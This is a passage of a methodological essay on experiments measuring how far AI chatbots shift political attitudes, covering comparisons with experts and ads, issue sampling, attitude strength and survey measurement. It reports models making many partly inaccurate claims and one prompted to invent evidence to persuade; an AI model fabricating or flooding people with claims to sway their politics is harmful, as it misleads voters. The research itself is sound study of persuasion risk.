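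The AI did 4.2 points worse under the limits and no longer led the coached debaters. The difference between them was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Much of the AI's advantage over experts therefore came from how much it could write and how fast. The experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered more, because the researchers changed both together.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is persuasive because it makes many factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants' ratings also support this explanation. When the AI was slowed down, its scores for strong arguments and for teaching people something each fell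 by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as its scores for being enjoyable or understanding.

But nobody randomly assigned the number of claims, and one comparison fits the theory poorly. The coached debaters' 54% increase was only 1.6 extra claims, so they went from about three claims per conversation to fewer than five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and did no better. Perhaps the debaters chose their facts more carefully, or had some other strength that made up for having fewer claims.

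Slowing the AI down helps researchers explain an effect, but it doesn't help them predict the effect a chatbot would have in a real campaign, because a campaign would have no reason to make its chatbot wait a minute and a half before each short reply.

### Advertisements, and a video that did not play

A campaign manager is more likely to compare a chatbot with an advertisement than with a skilled debater. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks*, Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 19,145 people in two surveys, in August and November 2025. The August survey was meant to compare four of the models with advertisements on two issues: in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status, and a $15 minimum wage, which the persuaders argued against.

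On immigration, all four models had larger effects than the advertisement, ranging from 18.8 percentage points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 13.5 for the advertisement. On the minimum wage, a technical fault meant that people assigned to the advertisement saw a blank page. Chen and colleagues moved them into the placebo group, which is reasonable because they had been randomly assigned and saw no argument. But this left no advertisement effect to compare with the chatbots' 13.6-point effect.

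The researchers took the missing figure from an earlier paper by an overlapping team, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). In a nearly identical survey that March, a minimum-wage advertisement had moved people by 9.7 points. The two groups of participants differed somewhat in their politics, so the researchers reweighted the earlier results, giving more weight to people who resembled the new participants. This reduced the advertisement's effect to 5.9 points, which by itself roughly doubled the chatbots' lead, from 3.9 points to 7.7. Reweighting tends to make an estimate less precise, but the published standard error halved, from 1.6 points to 0.8, which is a reason for caution.

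The immigration results offer a way to check how safe such borrowing is, because both surveys used the same 43-second video. These are the effects on the share of people taking the persuader's side, in percentage points:

| Survey | Issue | Chatbots | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Immigration | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| | Minimum wage | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| | Transgender people's use of restrooms | 6.0 | 9.8 |
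| August 2025 | Immigration | 20.3 | 13.5 |
| | Minimum wage | 13.6 | Borrowed: 9.7, or 5.9 after reweighting |

The same video was 5.6 points less effective in August than in March, a bigger drop than chance would usually produce. If this video had also failed to play, and the team had used the March figure without adjusting it, the chatbots' lead on immigration would have been about 1 point instead of 7.

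The table also complicates the 2026 paper's main conclusion, that newer models have overtaken advertisements which older ones only matched. On immigration, the chatbots' effect was 20.3 points both times, and the gap opened because the advertisement did worse. Answers on the full five-point scale support the conclusion more, since the chatbots' effect rose by about 0.09 of a scale point while the advertisement's fell by about 0.10. Even that rise may not be due to better models. The March chatbot was told to keep each reply under 60 words and typically wrote about 290 words per conversation on immigration, while the August chatbots typically wrote more than 600. The limit may have made the March chatbot less persuasive, given what happened when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's speed and length.

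Each of these surveys also used only one advertisement per issue, so the results depend on which one the researchers picked. For an experiment in December 2024, Chen and colleagues chose a three-minute video of a teacher because it had performed very well in earlier research, and it was almost exactly as persuasive as the chatbots. An average advertisement would probably have been less persuasive than the chatbots. A strong advertisement is the right comparison for testing whether AI beats the best existing methods, but a random sample of real advertisements is better for estimating how much a typical campaign would gain from using AI.

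The November survey could have repeated the failed comparison, but Chen and colleagues left out advertisements, reasoning that earlier models had already beaten them and that good estimates existed. As a result, three of the seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most persuasive in November, were never compared with an advertisement in the same survey. Their effects also can't be compared with those measured in August, because the November chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view.

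The team would probably have caught the blank page if they had run a cheap pilot asking a few dozen people in each group to describe what they had just watched. If a comparison still fails, the safest fix is to recruit new participants and randomly assign them to the chatbot, the advertisement or the placebo, all in the same week.

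## Choosing the issues and allowing for what people already believe

In Chen and colleagues' March 2025 survey, the chatbots' effect was 20.3 percentage points on college tuition for immigrants but only 6.0 on transgender people's use of restrooms. A study of tuition alone would have found an effect more than three times as large as a study of restrooms alone. Any study that tests a few hand-picked issues therefore risks overstating or understating how persuasive AI is. Someone who knows the subject well could also deliberately choose issues that make AI look powerful or harmless, while reporting every result accurately.

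### How strongly people hold a view

Attitude strength is how firmly someone holds an attitude. Social psychologists usually measure its components separately: how much the person cares about the issue (importance), how sure they are of their view (certainty) and how much they know about the subject (knowledge). These differ from position, which is where the person falls on the scale from opposition to support. A dentist who has campaigned for the drinks tax and a student who first heard of it in the survey might both rate it 70. A rating of 50 is even harder to interpret, because it could come from someone who has weighed the evidence for years or from someone who has no view.

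The components don't always go together, since people can evidently be fairly sure of their views on issues they don't much care about. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, asked 1,500 British adults about one policy each, drawn from a set of 60. On 0–100 scales, people rated the importance of their issue at 43 on average and their confidence in their view at about 63.

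Psychologists often describe strong attitudes as ones that last, resist attack and guide behaviour. This can lead to circular reasoning if researchers infer that people's attitudes were strong because they resisted the chatbot, then use that strength to explain the resistance. To avoid this, researchers need to ask participants before the conversation how important the issue is to them, how certain they are of their view and how much they know about the issue.

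Attitude strength matters partly because people with strong views have often heard the arguments already. In a crude model, a person's attitude is the average of all the arguments they have heard, each scored from 0 to 100 by how far it favours the tax. Suppose one person has heard two arguments and another has heard 30, and both average 40. A chatbot then gives each of them six arguments that each score 90. If all six are new to both people, the first moves to 77.5 and the second to 48.3. If the second person had already heard four of the six, they would move only to 43.1.

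Opinions tend to move more on low-salience issues, which get little public attention. One likely reason is that most people have heard few arguments about these issues and don't know where their party stands. Similarly, Broockman and Kalla found that voters' opinions in 2020 moved more when they knew less about the candidate. Salience is only a rough guide to how strongly people hold their opinions, since fishing quotas rarely make the news but matter enormously to people who fish for a living.

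### Ceiling effects

Participants' starting positions also limit how much change a study can measure. Someone who rates the tax 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points, however persuasive the chatbot is. If the chatbot would otherwise move everyone by 12 points, and a fifth of the participants start at 95, the measured average falls to 10.6. This ceiling effect can also hide the difference between a brilliant persuader and a competent one, because both may move participants to the top of the scale.

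In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues guarded against this by choosing ten stances with moderate public support. Several of the ten include a drawback, as in reaching net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. This wording presumably lowers initial support and leaves the AI more room to persuade people, which is reasonable as long as readers know about it.

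### 707 issues

After those ten stances, the researchers used a set of 697. They ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 participants in total. Some people took part in more than one study, so the number of different people was 42,357. Each person rated a stance on three 0–100 questions before and after the conversation. People could leave after two turns, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

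The average effect was 9.4 points. A 200-word message moved people by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did, roughly 3 points less than a conversation with the same model. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

The main purpose of the experiments was to find out what makes a model more persuasive. The researchers varied several features at random and compared others across models:

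| Feature | Change in effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | +1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open-source models) | +2.3 |
| The same method (leading commercial models) | +0.6 |
| Training the model to imitate successful conversations | +0.3, not significant |
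| Information prompt instead of a bare instruction to persuade | +2.3 |
| Giving the model personal details about the participant | +0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among commercial models, whose developers used different and undisclosed post-training methods, the gain from size was only 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be about the same size, so the 3.5-point gap between them probably reflects post-training. Picking the best reply also made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-source model, at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without access to the biggest models.

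The effect of personalisation did not exceed one point in any version tested, which was less than many people had feared. Results from other studies differ on how much it helps.

The successful methods all had high information density, the number of checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, with a wide interval of 0.09 to 0.99. As in the 2026 experiments, nobody randomised the number of claims itself, and a prompt that asks for facts may also change a model's tone or how well it organises its case.

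Greater persuasiveness tended to come with lower accuracy. Overall, the fact-checking model rated 81% of claims as more accurate than not. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% under the information prompt and 78% under the other prompts. The newer version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's.

Inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason the claims persuade people. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. That model was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information prompt. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying makes a model more persuasive.

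The researchers also used machine learning to pick the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, prompt and other settings. The effect in these was 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. The AI made an average of 22.5 claims in each of these conversations, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conversations.

### What hundreds of issues buy

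Rauchfleisch and Jungherr provide the best evidence on how much the effect varied between issues. For a study of disclosure, they wanted issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, so they ranked 688 of the stances by their effects in the 2025 experiments, with small adjustments for lopsided opinion and near-duplicate wording, and chose 60. Effects on these ranged from 10.1 to 21.3 points. The weakest was at the 66th percentile of the pool, so about two-thirds of the stances had smaller effects. The same chatbots could therefore produce an average effect of 8 points or 14, depending on which stances a team chose.

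Recruiting more people doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the true effects vary between issues with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a team has 5,000 participants, split evenly between the chatbot and a control chat. If views are as spread out as in the drinks-tax example, the margin of error on the average effect depends heavily on the number of issues:

| Issues tested | Margin from the choice of people | Margin from the choice of issues | Combined 95% margin |
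|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±1.0 | ±5.5 | ±5.6 |
| 10 | ±1.0 | ±2.5 | ±2.7 |
| 50 | ±1.0 | ±1.1 | ±1.5 |
| 500 | ±1.0 | ±0.4 | ±1.1 |

With only two issues, even a million participants would barely improve the estimate. Adding issues improves it more, and most of that benefit comes from the first 50 or so. These margins of error assume that the team drew its issues at random. If it chose two favourites instead, no formula can estimate the error.

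Spreading participants across many issues makes the result for each one less certain. In the 2025 experiments, each of the 697 stances had about 100 persuasive conversations but only about eight control conversations. On the same assumptions, an estimate for a single stance using only its own control group would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Pooling the control groups cuts this to under 4 points, but only if opinion drifts equally on every issue when nobody is arguing about it. Some of the stances at the top of the ranking probably ranked there by luck, and a repeat of the experiments would find smaller effects on them.

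The 697 stances were also not a random sample of political issues. The researchers collected 611 topics from the polling company YouGov and had GPT-4o remove those that were irrelevant, too specific to Britain or about named individuals, which left 384. GPT-4o then wrote another 360 stances to cover 15 policy areas, and the researchers cut the combined list by hand. The paper calls the issues politically balanced, but it classifies 49% of the stances as leaning towards Labour and 31% towards the Conservatives. Leaving out named individuals matters more than this imbalance, because it excludes party leaders and candidates, and decades of research had found that people's views of them were the hardest to change.

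### Candidates and a ballot measure

Lin and colleagues did study candidates in experiments that *Nature* published in December 2025. About two months before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The team ran a similar test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and later ran candidate experiments in Canada and Poland.

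| Contest | Whose views | Shift towards the chatbot's side (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| US president, chatbot for Harris | Likely Trump voters | 3.9 |
| US president, chatbot for Trump | Likely Harris voters | 1.5 |
| Canadian and Polish elections, 2025 | Opposition voters | About 10 |
| Massachusetts, chatbot for legalisation | Sceptics | Nearly 15 |

The candidate figures come from AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* puts the shift among Harris supporters at more than two points. The last row comes from Petrova's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* (2025). David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that about one person in ten in Canada and Poland changed how they said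 they would vote. As in Britain, facts seemed to account for much of the effect, which fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the chatbots from using evidence.

The strength of people's prior views is the obvious explanation for the differences. By late 2024, Americans had been arguing about Trump for nine years, while probably few people in Massachusetts had a settled view on psychedelics. Petrova suggests that chatbots may be especially powerful where voters have less entrenched identities. Canada and Poland partly fit this explanation, since Mark Carney had led Canada's Liberals only since March 2025 and Karol Nawrocki, who won in Poland, had never held elected office.

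A ceiling effect can't explain the small American shifts. Committed Trump voters started near one end of the preference scale and had room to move across almost all of it, yet they moved less than 4 points. The sceptics in Massachusetts also had plenty of room to move, and they shifted substantially.

Better models might have increased the effects in Canada and Poland, but the Massachusetts experiment came before those two and found the largest effect. It had only about 500 participants, according to Scientific American, so its estimate is rough, though chance is unlikely to explain a gap of around 10 points. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. This might have made the effects smaller than those in the British experiments, where the models were told to hide their goal, but it doesn't explain why the effects differed between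 contests.

Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. The outcome measures may not be comparable, because leaning towards one of two rivals is a different judgement from rating a single candidate or a policy. Voters also had no party label to guide them, as with the ballot measures that Kalla and Broockman studied, so they may have been open to argument even if they cared a lot about drugs. Four contests that differed in many ways are too few to separate these explanations. Lin and colleagues' results are consistent with an effect of prior strength, but a proper test would compare people with strong and weak views on the same question.

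### Room to move

The 2026 contest between AI and expert persuaders comes closer to that test. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether 14 characteristics of the participants affected the AI's lead over human persuaders. After correcting for the number of tests, they found an effect for only two, knowledge of the issue and prior agreement with the stance. The AI led by 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of knowledge and by 5.4 among those at the 75th. It led by 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of agreement, but by only 3.7 among those at the 75th.

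The researchers note that people who already agreed may have had less room to change. How much of the gap this explains depends on how attitudes move. Suppose the two groups started at 30 and 70 on the scale, leaving 70 and 30 points of room. If a persuader closes a fixed share of the remaining distance, a lead of 8.7 in the first group implies a lead of 8.7 × 30 ÷ 70 = 3.7 in the second. That matches the published figure, so under this assumption the difference in room explains the whole gap.

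But a persuader might instead add a fixed number of points until people reach the top of the scale. The AI moved people by about 14 points on average in these studies, which would take someone from 70 to 84, well short of 100. Room to move would then explain very little. The starting points of 30 and 70 are invented, so the close match under the first model doesn't prove that model right.

The AI's lead may be larger among opponents because they are easier for anyone to persuade, not because AI is especially good at persuading them. If people who already agree are less than half as easy to move, whether by a human or an AI, any lead among them shrinks in proportion. This is less of a problem when comparing people by knowledge, since an informed person can hold any position on the scale. The smaller lead among informed people fits the idea that the AI wins by supplying facts, because they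 would already have known more of those facts.

Researchers could settle much of this by randomising which side the AI argues. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who starts at 70 has 30 points of room to move if the AI argues for the policy and 70 if it argues against. If room to move matters most, that person should move much further down than up. If strength of belief matters, people who start at the same point should move less in both directions the more certain they are.

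The AI's lead in these studies also varied widely across the ten issues, from 3.0 to 9.6 points.

### Do opponents resist?

Political psychologists have long disagreed about how people respond to evidence against their own side. On one view, associated with Dan Kahan and with Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, people defend their group's position by finding fault with unwelcome evidence and accepting whatever suits them. If so, persuasion should work poorly on opponents and might even push them further away. The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues instead, in his 2022 book *Persuasion in Parallel*, that people with different views respond to the same information by moving in the same direction and by similar amounts.

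Suppose supporters of a policy start at 75, opponents start at 25, and both hear the same argument for it. If both groups update in parallel, they might end at 83 and 33, still 50 points apart. If opponents resist the argument, they stay near 25 or fall below it.

The AI experiments are strong evidence that people don't strongly resist opposing arguments, at least on policies. In the 2025 British studies, people who initially disagreed moved by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 points across all participants. Vargiu and Nai point out that chatbots in the American election persuaded the candidate's opponents more than existing supporters. The effects aren't strictly parallel either, because opponents moved further. Coppock's account could explain the difference if supporters had little room left to move on the scale. Another possible explanation is that opponents learned more because they had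 heard less of the other side's case.

The small effect of personalisation also supports Coppock. Tailoring a message helps only if people respond differently to the same arguments, and Hackenburg and colleagues read their result as evidence that such differences are small. They also cite a finding by Tappin, Adam Berinsky and Rand that partisans were just as receptive to a message when their own party's leader took the other side. This counts against explaining the small American effects by party loyalty alone.

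People can resist an argument and still be moved by it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who had been less supportive of the policy were angrier and silently argued back more, much as theories of motivated reasoning predict. Even when people shift towards the AI's position on average, a minority may move away from it. The people most determined not to listen may also never sign up for a study that involves discussing politics with an AI.

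### A procedure

1. **Define the population of issues.** "Political issues" is too vague to sample from. "Every measure on a US state ballot since 2016" is a usable population, and so is "every policy in the main parties' latest manifestos". If the concern is elections, the population has to include candidates.

2. **Draw issues at random.** A team may want equal numbers from each policy area or political side, but it should draw at random within each group. Fifty issues are much better than two. If the team must drop some, it should publish the rule and the list of those it dropped.

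3. **Check that the model will argue every stance.** Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found in a trial that their model declined to promote a flat tax in five of ten attempts. They softened the wording, and it then complied every time. A team that missed this would have mistaken the model's refusals for voters' resistance.

4. **Measure position and strength before the conversation.** One question each on importance and certainty adds only seconds. A short quiz is better than asking people how much they know. It also helps to ask which arguments they have already heard, though preferably after the conversation, so as not to give the AI's case away.

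5. **Randomise which side the AI argues.** This separates room to move from strength, and it stops a team from choosing only the sides that are easiest to defend.

6. **Treat the issues as a sample in the analysis.** The statistical model should let the effect vary from issue to issue, so that the margin of error reflects the choice of issues as well as the choice of people. The team should also repeat the analysis with each issue left out in turn, as *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* did with its petitions, to see whether one topic is producing the result.

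7. **Publish the effect for every issue.** Each estimate needs its interval, along with the average starting position and strength. Where there are few participants per issue, the team should pull extreme estimates towards the average.

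## Measuring attitudes with survey questions

Nobody can observe an attitude directly. When a participant rates a drinks tax 60 out of 100, the number reflects their opinion but also the wording of the question, their mood and how they tend to use rating scales. The same person might answer 70 tomorrow without having changed their mind.

### One question or several

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people rather than from noise. Averaging several questions raises it, because the noise partly cancels out. If a scale has k questions and the average correlation between them is r, its reliability is roughly kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). If r is 0.5, one question has a reliability of 0.5, three have 0.75 and ten have 0.91.

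Random noise in people's answers doesn't bias the treatment effect measured in points, because it affects both groups alike. But it widens the margin of error and makes the effect look smaller in standard deviations. Suppose a chatbot moves people by 8 points and their true opinions have a standard deviation of 24. Answers to a single question would then have a standard deviation of about 34, so the effect would be 0.24 SD. With a three-question average, the same 8-point effect would be 0.29 SD. A team that asked only one question after the conversation would need 50% more participants to measure the effect equally precisely.

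Adding questions helps only if they measure the same thing. For their immigration study, Argyle and colleagues averaged three seven-point questions, on border security spending, the number of immigrants and business-sponsored visas. The questions' factor loadings, which show how closely each one tracks what the three share, were 0.50, 0.91 and 0.75, respectively. These loadings imply a respectable reliability of about 0.75, but the border question is a poor fit, presumably because many people want both more immigrants and a well-guarded border.

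A broad scale can also dilute an effect. If a chatbot argued only about business visas and moved that answer by 9 points, the three-question average would move by 3. Chen and colleagues instead used a single five-point question, which matched the chatbot's argument exactly but was noisier than an average of several questions. The best choice is usually two or three differently worded questions about the one policy under discussion.

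### Wording and the habit of agreeing

Americans support spending on "assistance to the poor" much more than spending on "welfare". In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) repeated this classic comparison on three samples and found that saying "assistance to the poor" raised support by 17 to 20 points out of 100. Few chatbots have shifted attitudes that much in ten minutes. In *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) showed people small falls in unemployment and inflation and asked whether things had got better. Ratings of the same figures were 5 to 10 points lower when the question mentioned the opposing party.

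The wording of a survey question can change the size of the measured treatment effect, so a 10-point shift on one wording isn't necessarily equivalent to a 10-point shift on another. But wording alone can't create an effect if both groups answer the same question.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, biases the measured effect of a conversation if the conversation makes people more inclined to agree. Suppose a chatbot raises true support for the drinks tax by 8 points and also makes people 5 points more likely to agree with any statement about it. The measured effect would be 13 points on "The government should tax sugary drinks" and, with the scoring reversed, 3 points on "The government should leave sugary drinks untaxed". Averaging the two gives the true effect of 8 points, which is why survey researchers like balanced scales, with equal numbers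 of statements for and against.

Chen and colleagues did not balance their agree–disagree statements, but their November survey allows a rough check for acquiescence because the chatbots always argued against the participant's position. If acquiescence had dominated the results, the chatbots should have done better when arguing for the statement than against it on both issues. On the five-point scale, all four models did better arguing for the statement on immigration, but worse arguing for it on the minimum wage. The two directions involved different people, so acquiescence may still have affected the results, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

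### Asking before as well as after

Most AI persuasion studies ask the same question before and after the conversation. If the two answers have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by 1 − r². When r is 0.8, this reduces the variance by 64%, so a study needs about a third as many participants for the same precision. Subtracting the first answer from the second is less efficient because it multiplies the variance by 2(1 − r). When r is 0.4, the variance is 20% higher than if the first answer were ignored.

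Researchers long avoided asking the same question twice because they feared the first answer would anchor the second. Someone who has just rated a tax 40 may feel silly rating it 60 ten minutes later. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) tested this in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, which randomly assigned respondents to different designs in six studies. Asking twice tended to give the same results with much better precision, and political scientists quickly adopted the practice.

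Jordan and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 13,163 people, running six experiments on each of three samples. Asking twice produced a smaller effect in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and the average reduction was 20% (interval 11.5% to 28.5%). In the three experiments built like AI persuasion studies, the average reduction was 21%, while standard errors fell by 31% to 48%. Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most cases, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias.

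For very large AI studies, that advice may be wrong. Suppose the drinks-tax chatbot has a true effect of 8 points and asking first shrinks it to 6.4. With a standard deviation of 30 and a correlation of 0.8, the typical error (bias and chance combined) would be:

| People in each group | Asked only afterwards | Asked before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 500 | 1.9 points | 2.0 points |
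| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 1.6 points |

Recruiting more participants reduces chance error but not the bias. A team with thousands of participants could measure the bias directly by asking a random quarter of them only afterwards. The experiments that Jordan and colleagues reran used a few sentences of text or a change of wording, so the reduction could be larger or smaller than a fifth in a ten-minute conversation.

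Spacing the two questions further apart doesn't seem to help. Jordan and colleagues found that putting extra questions between them, if anything, shrank the effects slightly more. Many participants don't keep track of their answers anyway. Among people whose answers changed, half said their view had stayed about the same and 11% said it had moved in the opposite direction. Asking people whether a chatbot changed their mind is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the change.

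A more radical design gives every participant both conditions in turn. It suits experiments on question wording but not persuasion, because an argument people hear in the first round can still affect their answers in the second. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that pooling the two rounds gives the true effect plus half the difference in carryover, meaning the lasting effect of the control condition minus that of the treatment. Suppose a persuasive chatbot shifts attitudes by 8 points. If people who meet it first keep the full shift through a neutral chat, and the neutral chat has no lasting effect, the pooled estimate is only 4. Researchers often test for carryover before pooling, but Liu and Zhang found that this test usually has less statistical power than the test of the treatment effect, so it can easily miss a serious problem.

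### Do people tell the researcher what they want to hear?

In one conversation that Chen and colleagues published, the chatbot introduces itself as an AI designed to discuss and persuade. The participant had rated the policy beforehand, and answered the same question again after reading several minutes of argument for one side. Participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. If such guesses change their answers, the change is called a demand effect. The placebo group had no comparable hint, so comparing the groups wouldn't remove this effect.

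Participants may also want to please a chatbot that has been polite and attentive. Or they may resent the pressure and refuse to admit that their views changed, in which case the study would understate the persuasion.

The simplest test for demand effects is to tell a random selection of participants what the researchers expect. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) did this in replications of five experimental designs, with over 12,000 participants. Knowing the researchers' intent did not change the treatment effects. Even paying participants to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently produce demand effects.

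De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, proposed pushing participants in both directions on purpose, to see how far their answers would move. Here is how that could work for the drinks tax, with invented averages:

| | Told that researchers expect high ratings | Told that researchers expect low ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading AI | 60 | 56 |
| Control chat | 51 | 49 |

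The smallest plausible effect is the persuaded group's score when pushed down minus the control group's score when pushed up, or 56 − 51 = 5. The largest is the persuaded group's score when pushed up minus the control group's score when pushed down, or 60 − 49 = 11. If ordinary participants' guesses influence them no more than these instructions do, the effect without demand lies between 5 and 11. In the version published in 2018, de Quidt and colleagues applied the method to 11 standard tasks from experimental economics and found bounds averaging 0.13 SD. They considered this modest, but on the drinks-tax scale it would be about 4 points, or half the chatbot's effect.

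*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* reviews the later evidence in economics and concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects, and that bounding them works well when doubts remain.

These results may not carry over to AI conversations. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) discusses Gaurav Sood's suggestion that Mummolo and Peterson may have found no demand effects because participants barely read the survey. Exchanging seven messages with a chatbot requires some attention, and it exposes people to an openly stated goal for longer than reading a paragraph does. No published AI persuasion study seems to have randomised demand instructions, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

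Some indirect evidence suggests that demand effects aren't the main cause of the measured persuasion. Jordan and colleagues found smaller effects when they asked people the same question twice, but the effects should have been larger if asking twice mainly helped people guess the hypothesis and oblige. Demand is also a poor explanation for differences between persuaders who argue equally openly. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI became less persuasive when it was slower and briefer, though its aim was just as easy to guess. Comparisons between two persuaders are therefore less vulnerable to demand effects than comparisons with a neutral chat.

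Testing for demand effects in an AI study would take little extra work. The team should give the instructions about the expected result after the conversation, just before the final rating, because participants who hear beforehand that the chatbot is expected to win may argue back harder. That would change how much the chatbot persuades them as well as how they report their attitudes.

### The same shift in different units

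Researchers report attitude change in scale points, in standard deviations or as a change in the share of people who support something. Suppose ten people answer a five-point question, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and answers of 4 or 5 count as support. Assume also that a control group wouldn't have moved. In each row below, the answers rise by a total of 4 points, or 0.4 per person:

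| Answers before | Answers after | Scale points | Standard deviations | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 2 2 3 3 4 4 5 5 | 1 2 2 3 3 4 4 5 5 5 | +0.4 | +0.27 | 40% to 50% |
| 1 1 2 2 3 3 4 4 5 5 | 2 2 2 2 3 3 5 5 5 5 | +0.4 | +0.27 | 40% to 40% |
| 1 1 1 1 2 2 2 2 2 2 | 1 1 1 1 2 2 2 2 4 4 | +0.4 | +0.77 | 0% to 20% |

A five-point scale has four steps, so a shift of 0.4 steps equals 10 points on a 0–100 scale in every row. The standard deviation of the first answers is 1.49 in the mixed group but only 0.52 among the opponents, who all start with similar views. Dividing by the opponents' standard deviation therefore makes the same shift look almost three times as large. Researchers who report shifts in standard deviations should say which group's standard deviation they used, and preferably use the general population's.

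The share of supporters changes only when people cross the line between opposition and support. Four people moved in the second row without crossing it, while both people who moved in the third row went from opposition to support. The change also depends on how many people are not yet supporters. If a chatbot converts a third of non-supporters, support rises by 33 percentage points in a group made up entirely of opponents, but by only 20 in a group where 40% already support the policy.

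Chen and colleagues' November survey, which allowed no neutral answers beforehand, shows how much this matters. Here are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the minimum wage:

| Who Claude argued with | Scale points | The same on a 0–100 scale | Binary measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of the increase | 0.41 | 10 | 20 percentage points |
| Supporters of the increase | 0.70 | 18 | 16 percentage points |

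Claude and the other three models all moved supporters further on the full scale but had a larger binary effect on opponents. Many supporters had probably started at "strongly agree", so a step down to "agree" left them on the same side. Chen and colleagues conclude from the binary results that chatbots were more persuasive when arguing for the two policies than against them, but on the minimum wage, the full-scale results show the opposite. The team preregistered the binary measure, so nobody chose it after the fact to get a bigger number, but readers need the results from both measures.

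"Percentage points" can refer to a share of the scale's length rather than a share of people who changed sides. For example, Argyle and colleagues scored attitudes from −1 to 1, a range of 2, and describe shifts of 0.05 to 0.08 as 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

Converting an effect from one unit to another requires knowing how the answers are spread. With a standard deviation of 30, the drinks-tax chatbot's 8-point effect is 0.27 SD. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the share of people above the midpoint rises from 50% to about 60.5%. If the control group had finished at 20 instead of 50, the same 8 points would have raised that share by only about 7 percentage points.

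### Learning, politeness or a new reading

A participant who rates a policy higher after the conversation may have learned something, may be humouring the chatbot, or may now understand the question differently.

A conversation can also change whom respondents picture when they read a question. Chen and colleagues' tuition question referred to "illegal immigrants". In the conversation they published, the chatbot spoke of "undocumented immigrants" and explained that states often require them to have lived there for a long time and finished high school there. Someone who first pictured a recent arrival might now picture a classmate of their own children. Their answer could rise a lot even if their opinion of each person hadn't changed. Arguably this is still persuasion, and campaigns do it all the time, but the effect might disappear once the other side supplied a different picture.

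A few extra questions can help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | What to add | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Questions about the specific claims the chatbot made | People believe more of those claims than the control group does |
| Politeness | Balanced statements, demand instructions, or a later survey with no visible link to the chatbot | The effect shrinks or disappears |
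| New reading | Versions of the question that describe exactly whom or what the policy covers | The vague question moves but the specific ones don't |

Questions that test whether people learned the chatbot's claims should cover false claims too, since people can learn those just as readily. The answers can only suggest whether learning changed attitudes. If the people who learned most also changed their attitudes most, they may have been paying more attention. To test whether learning caused the change, researchers would have to randomise which facts the chatbot could use.

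Argyle and colleagues added several measures after their AI messages, including how confident people were in their views and who they thought had written the message. They also asked whether people on the other side of the issue were reasonable and deserved respect. On immigration, attitudes to the policy generally shifted while these answers didn't. If the messages had simply made people answer every question more agreeably, both should have risen. Participants might still have tailored only their answers about the policy, since the message was about that.

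Actions are harder to give out of politeness, particularly when they cost money, though people don't always act on the attitudes they report.

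## Measuring what people do

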